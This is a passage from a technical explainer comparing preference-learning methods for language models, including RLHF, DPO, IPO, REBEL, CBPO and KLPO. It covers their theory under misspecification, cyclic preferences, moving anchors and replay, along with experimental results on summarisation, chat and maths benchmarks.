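If only the policy is restricted, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best available policy for J, while DPO fits a compromise between contradictory comparisons. If only the reward model is restricted, RLHF's reward-learning stage loses the difference between A and C, and later optimisation cannot recover it. DPO still reaches π* in this case because it has no separate reward model.

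Shi and colleagues prove that these rankings hold in general, though the methods may tie. When both models are misspecified but can express the same reward differences, RLHF and offline DPO do equally well. If one model is more expressive than the other, either method can do better.

Sampling pairs from the current policy helps in some of these cases. In the last row, it would raise DPO's J from 0.600 to about 0.6547, above RLHF's. When only the policy is restricted, it would close almost all of the gap to RLHF's 0.6548. Shi and colleagues construct another example of this kind in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring its loss close to J.

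So which model is more likely to be too weak? Shi and colleagues argue that it is usually the policy. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. The target policy multiplies π_ref's probability for a token by exp(q*/β) and renormalises, where

q*(token) = β log E_{π_ref}[ exp(r/β) | text so far, token ]

and the average runs over π_ref's possible continuations. Suppose the task is to find the prime factors of a long number. A reward model could check an answer by testing the factors and multiplying them, but at small β the target policy has to begin with the correct first digit, which requires knowing the factors in advance.

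The same difference affects how much data the methods need, even when both models can represent their targets. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. The policy's target for that token also includes the expected value of the second token, which can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits the sparsity has a squared error in reward differences of at most order k log(d)/n, ignoring smaller terms. DPO's squared error is at least of order d/n once n exceeds roughly d².

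The practical advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features mattered. With d = 4,096 and 5% relevant features, the two rates differ by a factor of about 2.4 before constants. The better rate also requires a search over sparse models that is generally hard to compute. Shi and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(k log(d)/n) for a computationally efficient alternative. When n is large enough for the lower bound on DPO to apply, this bound is weaker than d/n, so it doesn't establish an advantage.

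Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak and also when both were, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model in the second case. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a dedicated reward model learned preferences from less data than DPO's implicit reward did. The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but freezing blocks also changes how easily a network trains, so these runs don't isolate the effect of what it can represent.

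### Are large transformers close to realisable?

The examples above have one free parameter, while a language model has billions. A data set of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 responses, so an 8-billion-parameter model has 40,000 parameters for each response. If the gradients of the responses' log-ratios are linearly independent, a small parameter change can produce any set of small changes to those log-ratios. Training also seems to separate pairs easily. In the summarisation experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, DPO reached an average gap of 73 between log-ratios. Misspecification is therefore unlikely to prevent a large model from fitting its training pairs.

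The policy also has to match π* on the vast number of responses outside the data. No model can represent every distribution over that many responses, but it only needs to represent π*, which is far from arbitrary. π* is built from π_ref, which the policy class contains, and a reward that often comes from a network of similar size. A large transformer can plausibly get very close to π* if the reward depends on tone or format. This is much less plausible if the reward depends on solving factoring or similar search problems.

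A larger β brings π* closer to π_ref, which reduces both the approximation error and the improvement available. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the unbalanced data cause DPO to reduce the reward however large β is.

How well the model must approximate π* depends on coverage. The earlier bound on the gap in J, which is the square root of the error variance under μ times coverage constants, doesn't require realisability. If some available policy has a small error variance under μ, the exact minimiser of the pairwise squared loss on independent draws from μ has an error variance at least as small. But the coverage constants can be large, so a policy that nearly matches π* on the data can still be far from it on its own responses.

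Training can also reach fewer policies than the architecture can represent. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a restriction on the policy class, because a short training run can only move the parameters a limited distance. Small adapters restrict the class further. A direct test would train the same large model on two large data sets with the same exact rewards but very different pair frequencies. If the model can come close to representing the target policy and the optimiser works well, the two trained policies should nearly agree.

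### Preferences that no reward can explain

A fully flexible policy doesn't help if no reward function fits the feedback. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that preferences can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, 70% of raters might prefer A to B, 70% B to C, and 70% C to A.

DPO still returns a policy, but which policy depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose π_ref is uniform, β = 1, and 80% of comparisons are between A and B, with 10% for each of the other two pairs. With unlimited labels, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.451, 0.228 and 0.321, which ranks C above B even though most raters prefer B to C. If a different pair is the most common, B or C can rank first instead.

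One sensible goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this cycle, that policy gives each response a probability of one third. It is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a response and the raters pick the winner. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Swamy and colleagues showing that losses on the gap between log-ratios cannot find this equilibrium in general.

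IPO's reward, the probability of beating a draw from μ, exists even for cycles, but fitting it from labels relies on both responses being independent draws from μ. For arbitrary pairs, IPO's average loss is, up to a constant,

Σ w(y,y′) ( h_π(y,y′) − [P(y ≻ y′) − ½]/β )²,

where w is the share of each pair in the data. As in the earlier example of squared loss on labels, the targets for A–B and B–C usually don't add up to the target for A–C, even for Bradley–Terry raters. IPO is therefore a misspecified regression even for a model with a separate parameter for every response. Independent draws give the pairs exactly the weights that make the compromise equal the difference in win probabilities against μ.

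Suppose the data on the cycle above contain equal numbers of B–C and C–A comparisons and no A–B comparisons. At β = 1, IPO fits a gap of 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, which puts B above A by 0.4. If each response appeared as often as it does here but the pairs were drawn independently, B would be above A by only 0.1. Data sets that always pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's answer also violate the assumption of independent draws.

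The exception is when the probability of preferring y to y′ is ½ + (r(y) − r(y′))/2. The differences between the preference probabilities and ½ then add up across pairs, and the pair frequencies no longer matter as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. Agarwal and colleagues identify this linear model as the one for which a squared loss on labels recovers the true reward. It requires all reward differences to lie between −1 and 1, and it excludes cyclic preferences.

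## What changes when the data and the anchor policy are renewed during training?

Most of the guarantees so far concern a single regression on a single data set. But developers can generate new responses as the model improves, move the anchor to a newer checkpoint, or do both. New responses reveal errors that the old data missed, while moving the anchor changes the target policy.

### REBEL as mirror descent

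REBEL renews both in every round. If each regression is exact, then

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(ηr(x,y)), where η = 1/β.

Gao and colleagues point out that this is a step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method in which each step balances improvement against divergence from the current point, measured here by KL. With exact steps, the average reward never falls from one round to the next, and bounded rewards limit how far the policy can move in one round. The shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks like 1/T over T rounds. The number of possible responses affects this rate only through its logarithm, which is about 216 for the 10^94 responses of 20 tokens counted earlier.

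Nobody can take an exact step with a real language model, but approximating the regression leads to another familiar algorithm. The earlier linear approximation of the log-ratio for a small parameter change Δ turns REBEL's loss into an ordinary least-squares problem, and solving that problem is one step of the Gauss–Newton method. Gao and colleagues prove that the smallest solution is

Δ = ηF† E[ A(x,y) ∇log π_t(y|x) ].

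Here A is the reward minus π_t's average reward on the prompt, F is again the Fisher information matrix, and F† is its pseudo-inverse. Both averages use an equal mixture of π_t and μ, the source of the second response in each pair. When μ = π_t, this is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001.

In the toy case, an ordinary policy gradient at π_ref changes the scores of A, B and C in proportion to −0.3, 0.16 and 0.14. B gains more than C because π_ref rarely produces C. Multiplying by F† gives the natural gradient, which removes this dependence on frequency and changes the scores by −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4, up to a shared constant. A step with η = 1 then gives π* exactly, because differences in log-probability are linear in the scores, so the approximation has no error.

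For a model with 8 billion parameters, F would have 6.4×10^19 entries. REBEL avoids computing F by running ordinary gradient descent on the original loss.

### The regret theorem

Gao and colleagues also give a guarantee for inexact regressions. They assume that in every round the new policy's mean squared error on reward differences is at most ε, for pairs with y from π_t and y′ from μ. This error includes any limit on what the model can represent. Let π° be any comparison policy and

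C_{μ→π°} = max π°(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Their Theorem 1 states that, with a suitable η, at least one of the policies from the T rounds satisfies

G(π°) − G(π̂) ≤ O( √(1/T) + √(C_{μ→π°} ε) ),

where G is the average reward without a KL penalty. Only the comparison policy needs coverage by μ.

To see why, let f_t be the reward function that round t actually fits, which is β log(π_{t+1}/π_t) up to a constant for each prompt. Each round is then an exact mirror-descent step on f_t. If the values of f_t on a prompt span at most 2M, the standard analysis bounds the average advantage of π° over π_t, measured by f_t, by

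KL(π°‖π_0)/(ηT) + ηM²/2.

Choosing η proportional to 1/√T makes this shrink like 1/√T.

We then have to replace f_t with the true reward, which introduces an error equal to the average error of f_t on pairs with one response from π_t and one from π°. The training pairs already have one response from π_t, so only the other response changes distribution, from μ to π°. This change multiplies the mean squared error by at most C_{μ→π°}. Offline DPO lacks this guarantee because its data may not contain the responses that the trained policy will give.

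When μ is π_t, coverage changes during training. For the policy that always answers C, the coverage coefficient is 10 at π_ref, 3.1 after one exact round and 1.6 after two. But the theorem assumes a small ε in every round and doesn't identify which round produced the good policy, so developers still have to evaluate the checkpoints.

### A moving anchor has a different final target

The theorem concerns plain reward, while J charges for distance from the original π_ref. Exact REBEL steps soon move away from the maximiser of J, because the effect of the reward compounds:

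π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(ηT r(x,y)).

This table follows the toy case with η = 1, starting at π_ref and measuring J at β = 1:

| Rounds | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.400, 0.100) | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | (0.215, 0.467, 0.318) | 1.103 | 0.844 |
| 2 | (0.056, 0.332, 0.612) | 1.556 | 0.631 |
| 3 | (0.010, 0.164, 0.825) | 1.815 | 0.259 |
| 5 | (0.000, 0.026, 0.974) | 1.973 | −0.169 |

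The first round reaches π*, and the second reaches the target for β = 0.5. By the third round, J is below its value for the untrained policy, although the average reward is still rising. In the limit, the policy always answers C.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, consider this a flaw because the policy no longer matches the raters' preferences. After five rounds, the policy's implicit reward relative to π_ref predicts that 99.3% of raters would prefer B to A, but the true figure is 73%.

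If a program checks the answers reliably, developers may want a policy that always gives the best answer. If the reward is a learned proxy, renewing the anchor removes the protection that the KL penalty was supposed to provide, because each round limits only the distance from the previous checkpoint. Stopping early or using a larger β in each round helps. T rounds solved exactly at Tβ end at the target for β, so two rounds at β = 2 would reach π* in the toy case. But developers would have to fix the number of rounds in advance.

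Old mistakes also persist when the anchor moves. With inexact regressions, the final policy is proportional to π_0 exp(η Σ_t f_t), so errors in the fitted rewards f_t add up over the rounds. Suppose a response has a reward 1 lower than every other response, and one bad regression makes its odds e^20 times too high. At η = 1, each later exact round would reduce those odds by only a factor of e, so undoing the mistake would take about 20 rounds. With the anchor fixed at π_ref, a single exact regression would undo it.

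However, that regression needs informative data. If both responses in a pair are drawn from a policy that gives the bad response 99.97% of the time, only about 0.06% of pairs compare the bad response with another. Drawing the second response from π_ref or a stored data set makes such comparisons common.

### Restoring the original target

Kim and colleagues suggest two repairs. One is to keep sampling from the latest policy but fix the anchor at π_ref, as online DPO normally does. The other keeps the moving anchor and changes the reward in each round to

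r̂_t(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π_t(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

This subtracts the implicit reward that the policy has already acquired. One exact step from any π_t then gives

β log(π_{t+1}/π_t) = r − β log(π_t/π_ref) + constant,

so β log(π_{t+1}/π_ref) equals r plus a constant, and π_{t+1} = π*. Suppose two unmodified rounds have already taken the toy policy to (0.056, 0.332, 0.612). The modified rewards of A, B and C are 2.188, 1.188 and 0.188, which reverse the original order and bring C back down to 0.318. At π* all three modified rewards are 0.844, so training stops there. For the squared loss, the repair is algebraically identical to using π_ref as the anchor.

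Kim and colleagues also allow a different coefficient β_c in the subtracted term. If ℓ_t is the log-ratio of π_t to π_ref, exact steps satisfy

ℓ_{t+1} = (1 − β_c/β)ℓ_t + r/β + constant.

The fixed point is π_ref exp(r/β_c)/Z, so β_c alone determines the final target. With a constant β, the steps converge only if β_c is between 0 and 2β. In the toy case with β = 1 and β_c = 0.5, they approach (0.056, 0.332, 0.612) instead of π*.

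In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked in the third of five rounds and then fell by less than one percentage point, while the modified version kept improving. This is consistent with the compounding formula, but the drop is small. The experiment used a very weak penalty (β_c = 0.0003), so it doesn't test whether the repair recovers π* at an ordinary β.

### Replaying responses from older checkpoints

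Generating text is slow, so developers often want to train on each response more than once. The anchor policy determines whether old and new responses can be used in the same regression.

CBPO, from Cheng and colleagues, keeps the reference policy π_ref fixed. It stores each prompt and response with its reward and its log-probability under π_ref, plus one normaliser per prompt. The target is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z however old the response is. Mixing old and new responses therefore doesn't change the optimum if the normaliser is exact, the data have full coverage and the model can represent the target.

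Cheng and colleagues tested the value of old responses by comparing buffers that held the latest 1, 4 or 16 rounds of the model's own responses with one that held every round. Average accuracy on four sets of maths problems rose from 43.1% with one round to 43.6% with 16 and 44.6% with all rounds. Among responses more than 16 versions old, replaying those with large residuals worked better than sampling evenly across ages, which suggests that old responses remain useful as long as the policy fits them badly.

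But a longer history also changes the mixture of data. Each buffer included 24 reference responses and three solutions from another model for every prompt. If training drew records uniformly, as the main method does, the policy's own responses made up about 0.5% of the training data when the buffer kept one round, and 37% by the end when it kept every round. The improvement could therefore come from training more on the policy's own responses, regardless of their age.

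REBEL and OAPL (the single-response method of Ritter and colleagues) each use one checkpoint as the anchor for a whole batch. Both need each response's reward and its log-probability under that checkpoint, and OAPL also needs an estimate of the normaliser. The target stays the same until the anchor changes, at which point OAPL also empties its buffer.

With a stale batch, the regression still has little data on responses the policy has only recently begun to give. Errors in the normaliser also matter more as the policy moves away from the sampler. In the lag experiments of Sakhi and colleagues, the choice of constant determined whether training remained stable.

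In KLPO, each response has its own anchor, and a batch can mix responses from many checkpoints, each with its own target. Zhang shows that the expected update is the gradient of a weighted sum of losses, one per checkpoint, so the weights affect the result even with unlimited data and model capacity.

Suppose the toy buffer contains responses from π_ref and from the policy after one exact round, with β = 1. Their targets are (0.215, 0.467, 0.318) and (0.056, 0.332, 0.612), respectively. With equal shares and exact normalisers, the response-level loss has its minimum at (0.141, 0.377, 0.482). If 90% of the responses come from π_ref, the minimum moves to (0.201, 0.441, 0.358). A temporary slowdown in some of the machines that generate text could therefore change what the policy learns by changing these shares.

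As new checkpoints replace old ones, KLPO's anchors also move away from π_ref, so the reward compounds as it does in REBEL. Zhang's framework allows any signal in place of the reward, so developers could subtract the log-ratio to π_ref here too, but they would then have to store or recompute π_ref's log-probabilities.

### What KLPO has to store

The response-level version needs a normaliser for every combination of prompt and checkpoint, which is hard to estimate from one response. Zhang's main version works on individual tokens instead. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and π_v the checkpoint that generated the response. The target for the next token is proportional to

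π_v(a|s) exp(A_v(s,a)/β),

where A_v(s,a) is the amount by which a raises the expected final reward if π_v writes the rest. This generally differs from the response-level target, which takes into account that later tokens will improve as well.

Estimating A_v would normally require a critic, but Zhang proves that the final reward R is enough. The average update direction is

Σ_u (R − βℓ_u) [ ∇log π(a_u|s_u) − E_{a∼π_v} ∇log π(a|s_u) ],

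where ℓ_u is the log-ratio of token u to π_v. The bracket averages to zero under π_v, so good or bad luck before the token adds noise but no bias. In the earlier search-tool example, with the trained policy starting at the sampler, the average update to the choice between P and Q is zero whether the tool returns a good or a bad page. One response per prompt is enough.

The second term in the bracket requires π_v's distribution over the next token at every position. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 1,000-token response would need 50 million stored probabilities. Zhang offers cheaper alternatives:

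- Store a few extra tokens drawn from each distribution. The update remains correct on average if the draws are independent of the token in the response.
- Store the most likely tokens and merge the rest into one category. This introduces a bias unless the rest is a single token.
- Store only the probability of the token in the response. This is the cheapest option and the least accurate.

The theory also requires responses to be complete and not filtered by outcome, so developers can't discard failed attempts before training. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

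### When generation and training software disagree

Small differences between generation and training probabilities can add up over a long response. If the probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the log-ratio is off by about 1 after 1,000 tokens. An importance weight would then be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. In the regression, the same mismatch acts like a reward error of about β, which is only 0.001 when β = 0.001.

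The anchor determines where this error enters:

| Design | Target | Effect of a probability mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference (CBPO) | π_ref exp(r/β)/Z for every response | none on the target if the same software scores π and π_ref |
| One anchor per batch (REBEL, OAPL) | π_t exp(r/β)/Z until the next anchor | shifts the anchor if π_t's probabilities come from the generation software |
| One anchor per response (KLPO) | a different target for each checkpoint | enters each log-ratio as part of the difference between sampler and trainer |

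When the anchor moves, a mismatch that keeps the same direction accumulates over the rounds, just as the reward does. A pairwise loss doesn't require the anchor to be the sampler, so recomputing the anchor's probabilities with the training software avoids this accumulation. Doing the same in OAPL would create a different problem, because its samples would estimate the normaliser for a slightly different anchor.

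KLPO treats the sampler's actual probabilities, including the effect of any temperature setting, as correct. It therefore accounts for the mismatch, but errors in the stored probabilities still distort the update.

### How fresh samples improve coverage

Renewing the data can help even when the anchor policy stays fixed. Kim and colleagues analyse online DPO with π_ref as the anchor throughout. In each round, the latest policy generates n pairs of responses, raters label them according to the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO fits a policy to only these new pairs.

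Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and π* gives each half the time, but π_ref gives one of them only 0.1% of the time. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, which is true of 0.2% of pairs from π_ref and 50% of pairs from π*. If the first round of training raises the rare response's probability to 5%, then 9.5% of pairs in the next round are informative. If it rises to 20%, 32% are. Each improvement in the policy makes the next batch more informative, which Kim and colleagues call the coverage improvement principle.

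The theorem covers policies proportional to π_ref exp(θ·φ(x,y)), where φ is a bounded list of features and some θ* gives exactly π*. Coverage here is the largest factor by which the variance of any combination of features under π* exceeds its variance under the sampler. In the example with two responses, this factor falls from 250 to 5.3 and then to 1.6. Let C(r) be the largest value of this factor when the sampler is a policy whose parameters are within distance r of θ*. C(r) is at most e^(2r), so a policy close to the target always has good coverage.

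If r_k is the distance from θ* after k rounds, the next round satisfies

r_{k+1}² ≲ constant × C(r_k)/n,

ignoring logarithms. Once n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), where R is the initial distance, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor. The threshold also depends on the number of features and on how much they vary under π*. With βR held constant, the squared error reaches a floor of order R²/n for a fixed number of features. For offline learning, Kim and colleagues construct cases in which no method using n pairs from π_ref can achieve a squared error better than order C(R)/n.

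For a final error of ε in the parameters, the total numbers of comparisons are roughly

offline: C(R)/ε²,

online: the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε).

With R = 10, C(R) = e^10 ≈ 22,000 and ε = 0.1, the offline total is about 2.2 million and the online total about 100,000, before constants. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation, because the factor multiplying C(R) falls from 1/ε² to log(1/ε). But the online total also contains R²/ε², so for very small ε, ignoring logarithms, both totals grow as 1/ε² and the online advantage levels off at a factor of about C(R)/R².

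Online sampling still needs a large first batch, because that batch comes from π_ref and must contain useful comparisons. Kim and colleagues show that if C(r) grows quickly enough with r, developers can use a large first batch, progressively smaller ones as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision.

Another proposal is to draw half of each batch from a distribution designed to vary all the features. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of samples needed no longer depends on C(R). Computing this distribution requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which isn't practical for a language model without further approximations.

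Numerical rewards can speed up learning further. For reward distillation with fresh samples and a fixed target, Kim and colleagues prove an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for online DPO, until errors in the reward model dominate. Their result allows more general models, but it assumes that coverage remains adequate whenever the average error is small. The earlier example, in which DPO greatly overrates one rare response, shows how this assumption can fail. When features are bounded, a small parameter error rules out this failure.

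Kim and colleagues tested online DPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The online version trained for five rounds on new responses, while an offline version made five passes over the first round's responses. Across five runs of each, the online version improved substantially, while the offline version stopped improving early and then declined. However, the online version received five times as many labelled pairs. Giving the offline version five separate batches from the initial policy would show how much of the gain came from better coverage rather than more data.

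## How do the regression methods perform in experiments?

Comparisons between training methods usually change the loss, the source of the responses, the strength of the KL penalty and the amount of data at the same time, so a better benchmark score can come from any of these.

### REBEL on summarisation in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tested REBEL on TL;DR summaries with fine-tuned Pythia models. For REBEL, PPO and iterative DPO, the policy generated new summaries of about 117,000 Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size scored them. Ordinary DPO used 92,900 stored preference pairs instead. GPT-4 then compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written ones.

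All four methods penalised KL divergence from the starting model with coefficient β = 0.05, so we can also estimate J as the reward score minus 0.05 times this divergence. The other columns are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL divergence | J (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | Untrained | 24.9% | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | −1.38 |
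| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 0.28 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | Untrained | 28.2% | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

REBEL has the highest win rate at both sizes, but on J it is roughly level with PPO. It earned slightly more reward than PPO by moving slightly further from the starting model. DPO scores below the untrained model on J, although its win rate as judged by GPT-4 is much higher. The J column is approximate because the listed settings generate text at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures favour likely responses, so the average log-ratio over these samples isn't exactly the policy's KL divergence.

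With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 78.1% of comparisons and DPO won 68.4%. The results for PPO (77.6%) and RLOO (77.9%) at this size come from earlier papers. RLOO is a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. With 600 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so the differences between REBEL, PPO and RLOO are too small to rank them.

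REBEL's clearer advantage was in speed and memory use. On the 2.8B model, it took less time and memory than PPO, which also has to update a critic, and than this version of RLOO, which generates four responses per prompt instead of REBEL's two.

The ranking also depends on tuning. On the 2.8B model, REBEL's win rate was 55.5% at η = 0.3, 59.9% at 0.7, 70.2% at 1 and 62.5% at 2. PPO's win rate was 67.4%, higher than REBEL's at each of these settings except η = 1.

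In the same runs, training stopped well short of the theoretical target. The implementation subtracts 0.05 times the log-ratio to the starting model from each reward, the correction that Kim and colleagues later recommended, so with exact steps the final policy would not depend on η. One pass over the prompts in batches of 512 gives about 230 rounds, and that many exact steps would close about 97% of the distance to the target even at η = 0.3. The four runs instead ended with KL divergences between 10.4 and 29.0, so the actual steps must have been far from exact.

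### REBEL on Llama 3

Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, pairing the best and worst of five responses. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round, so this comparison holds the data fixed.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
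| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5% |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4% |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

After one round, REBEL scores 3.4 points higher than DPO on the length-controlled measure and almost the same on the other two. The second round raised both AlpacaEval scores but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with an automatic judge. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts.

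These runs say little about whether regression recovers π*, because they used η = 10⁶ in the first round, or β = 0.000001. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.01 requires a gap of 10,000 between log-ratios. One pass at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁷ is very unlikely to get anywhere near this. While βh is tiny compared with the reward difference, the gradient of the squared loss is approximately

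−2β [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] [∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x)].

Training pushes the probability of the better response up and that of the worse one down, in proportion to the difference in reward. The KL penalty has almost no effect, and the model stays near its starting point because training takes only a few small steps.

### A test of REBEL by another group

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length. They trained each method in more than 200 settings that varied the hyperparameters, the data source and the base model (two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters), which makes weak baselines less likely than using a single default configuration. They report that QRPO consistently had the best reward scores and AlpacaEval results on chat. QRPO and REBEL also produced less length bias than DPO and SimPO, which were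 trained on preferences derived from the rewards.

In their coding experiment, the reward was the fraction of a LeetCode problem's tests that a program passed. The starting model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Average tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 ± 0.5% |
| Supervised training on correct programs | 18.8 ± 1.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3 ± 1.4% |
| REBEL | 26.1 ± 1.8% |
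| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4% |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0% |

Here DPO beat REBEL by about four points, although REBEL used the exact pass rates and DPO used only the order of each pair. On Llama 3, by contrast, REBEL's first round did slightly better than DPO on identical pairs. However, Matrenok and colleagues kept the anchor at π_ref and ran only REBEL's first iteration, which makes their version the same as reward-model distillation. Their result is therefore evidence against the squared pairwise loss on this task, but it doesn't test the repeated rounds of fresh data that REBEL's guarantee relies on.

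### Comparing losses on the same kind of data

In reasoning experiments, a program can check the answers, so there is no learned reward to exploit. Cheng and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, with versions of CBPO that each use a different kind of data.

The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, trained on 16,254 maths problems. For each problem, a larger model supplied two correct solutions and one incorrect solution. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 otherwise, and β was 0.2. The main runs on the smaller model generated 40 responses per problem and took 1,280 optimiser steps.

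The test set had 842 problems from the AIME25, MinervaMath, AMC23 and MATH500 benchmarks. Each model answered every problem 32 times. The scores below are mean accuracy, with equal weight for each benchmark.

| Training data | Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Untrained | 25.29% | 42.99% |
| stored | Supervised fine-tuning | 36.82% | 61.53% |
| stored | DPO | 37.03% | 61.87% |
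| stored | CBPO | 38.30% | 62.74% |
| fresh | REINFORCE++ | 39.81% | 64.29% |
| fresh | PPO | 41.25% | 67.67% |
| fresh | GSPO | 41.30% | 66.11% |
| fresh | DAPO | 41.37% | 66.65% |
| fresh | CBPO | 41.84% | 68.45% |
| fresh and old | TBRM | 42.31% | 69.23% |
| fresh and old | CBPO | 42.69% | 69.27% |
| stored and fresh | BRIDGE | 43.10% | 70.47% |
| all sources | CBPO | 44.57% | 72.81% |

REINFORCE++, GSPO and DAPO are policy gradient methods without a critic, and BRIDGE combines supervised and reinforcement learning. CBPO is ahead in every group, but its lead over the best competitor with fresh data is only 0.47 points on the small model and 0.78 on the large one. Its leads over TBRM are 0.38 and 0.04 points. The differences between data sources are much larger. On the small model, CBPO gains 3.5 points when it switches from stored to fresh responses, and another 2.7 when it uses every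 source.

Another experiment on the small model starts from the conventional pipeline, supervised fine-tuning followed by DAPO, and adds CBPO's ingredients one at a time:

| Training set-up | Mean accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DAPO | 42.24% | 64.02% |
| CBPO loss with the same solutions and fresh-response budget | 42.37% | 63.34% |
| Add incorrect solutions | 42.70% | 64.74% |
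| Also train on reference responses | 43.08% | 66.39% |
| Also keep responses from all earlier rounds | 44.57% | 68.46% |

Changing the loss accounts for only 0.13 points of the 2.33-point improvement, and the rest comes from training on more kinds of data. The new loss also lowers the share of problems solved at least once. The offline results are similar. CBPO scored 36.95% in a single run when it used only the correct solutions available to supervised fine-tuning, which scored 36.81%.

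These results support the practical advantage of squared regression, which is that one loss can use correct and incorrect solutions, reference samples and old responses together. They don't show that squared regression learns more from the same responses than a policy gradient does.

Single runs of other regression methods suggest the same conclusion. A*-PO, which trains on fresh responses, scored 41.34%, about the same as PPO and DAPO. With the same data sources and training budget as full CBPO, AGRO scored 43.21% and SPO, another method that accepts old and new responses, scored 43.45%. Although AGRO needs no estimate of Z(x), it came within 1.4 points of CBPO and beat every method in the main table that used only fresh responses, or only fresh and old ones. These comparisons omit OAPL, which would be a particularly useful baseline because Ritter and colleagues designed it for stale responses.

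### How much of a small lead is real?

The standard deviations that Cheng and colleagues report are hard to believe. On AIME25, every method has a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06 percentage points over five training seeds. This benchmark has 30 problems with 32 answers each, so one answer is worth 0.104 points. For every method at both model sizes, the five runs therefore differed by at most one correct answer in 960.

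Random sampling alone should cause far more variation. Suppose a model solves ten of the problems half the time and never solves the others. Its accuracy would be 16.7%, close to the small models' scores, and its number of correct answers would have a standard deviation of about nine, even without any differences in training. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, and until it is explained, we can't use the reported deviations to judge which differences are reliable.

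A rough estimate along these lines gives a standard error of about 0.3 points for one run's average over the four benchmarks. With five runs per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods would be about 0.2 points, before adding any variation from training. The leads of 0.47 points over DAPO and 0.38 over TBRM on the small model are therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and the 0.04-point lead over TBRM on the large model provides none. The improvement from using all sources is much too big for answer sampling to explain.

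Some of the improvement in the main table probably comes from learning to finish within the length limit. The main settings cap responses at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers. Untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.1% on MATH500 in the standard evaluation and 80.7% with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The fully trained model scored 73.0% in the standard evaluation, lower than the untrained model with the longer limit.

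The shorter length limit doesn't explain all of the gain. With the longer limit, CBPO training still raised the small model's MATH500 score from 80.7% to 95.0%, and the large model's average over five benchmarks from 64.5% to 87.4%. Cheng and colleagues compare only trained and untrained models at this length, so we don't know whether CBPO would keep its lead over DAPO or TBRM when answers aren't cut off.

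### The normaliser and the generation budget

CBPO needs samples from π_ref to estimate Z(x), and Cheng and colleagues tested how many are enough. They changed the number used in the estimate while keeping the training responses and update schedule fixed:

| Reference samples per problem | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 | 42.36% |
| 16 | 44.15% |
| 24 | 44.56% |
| 32 | 45.27% |

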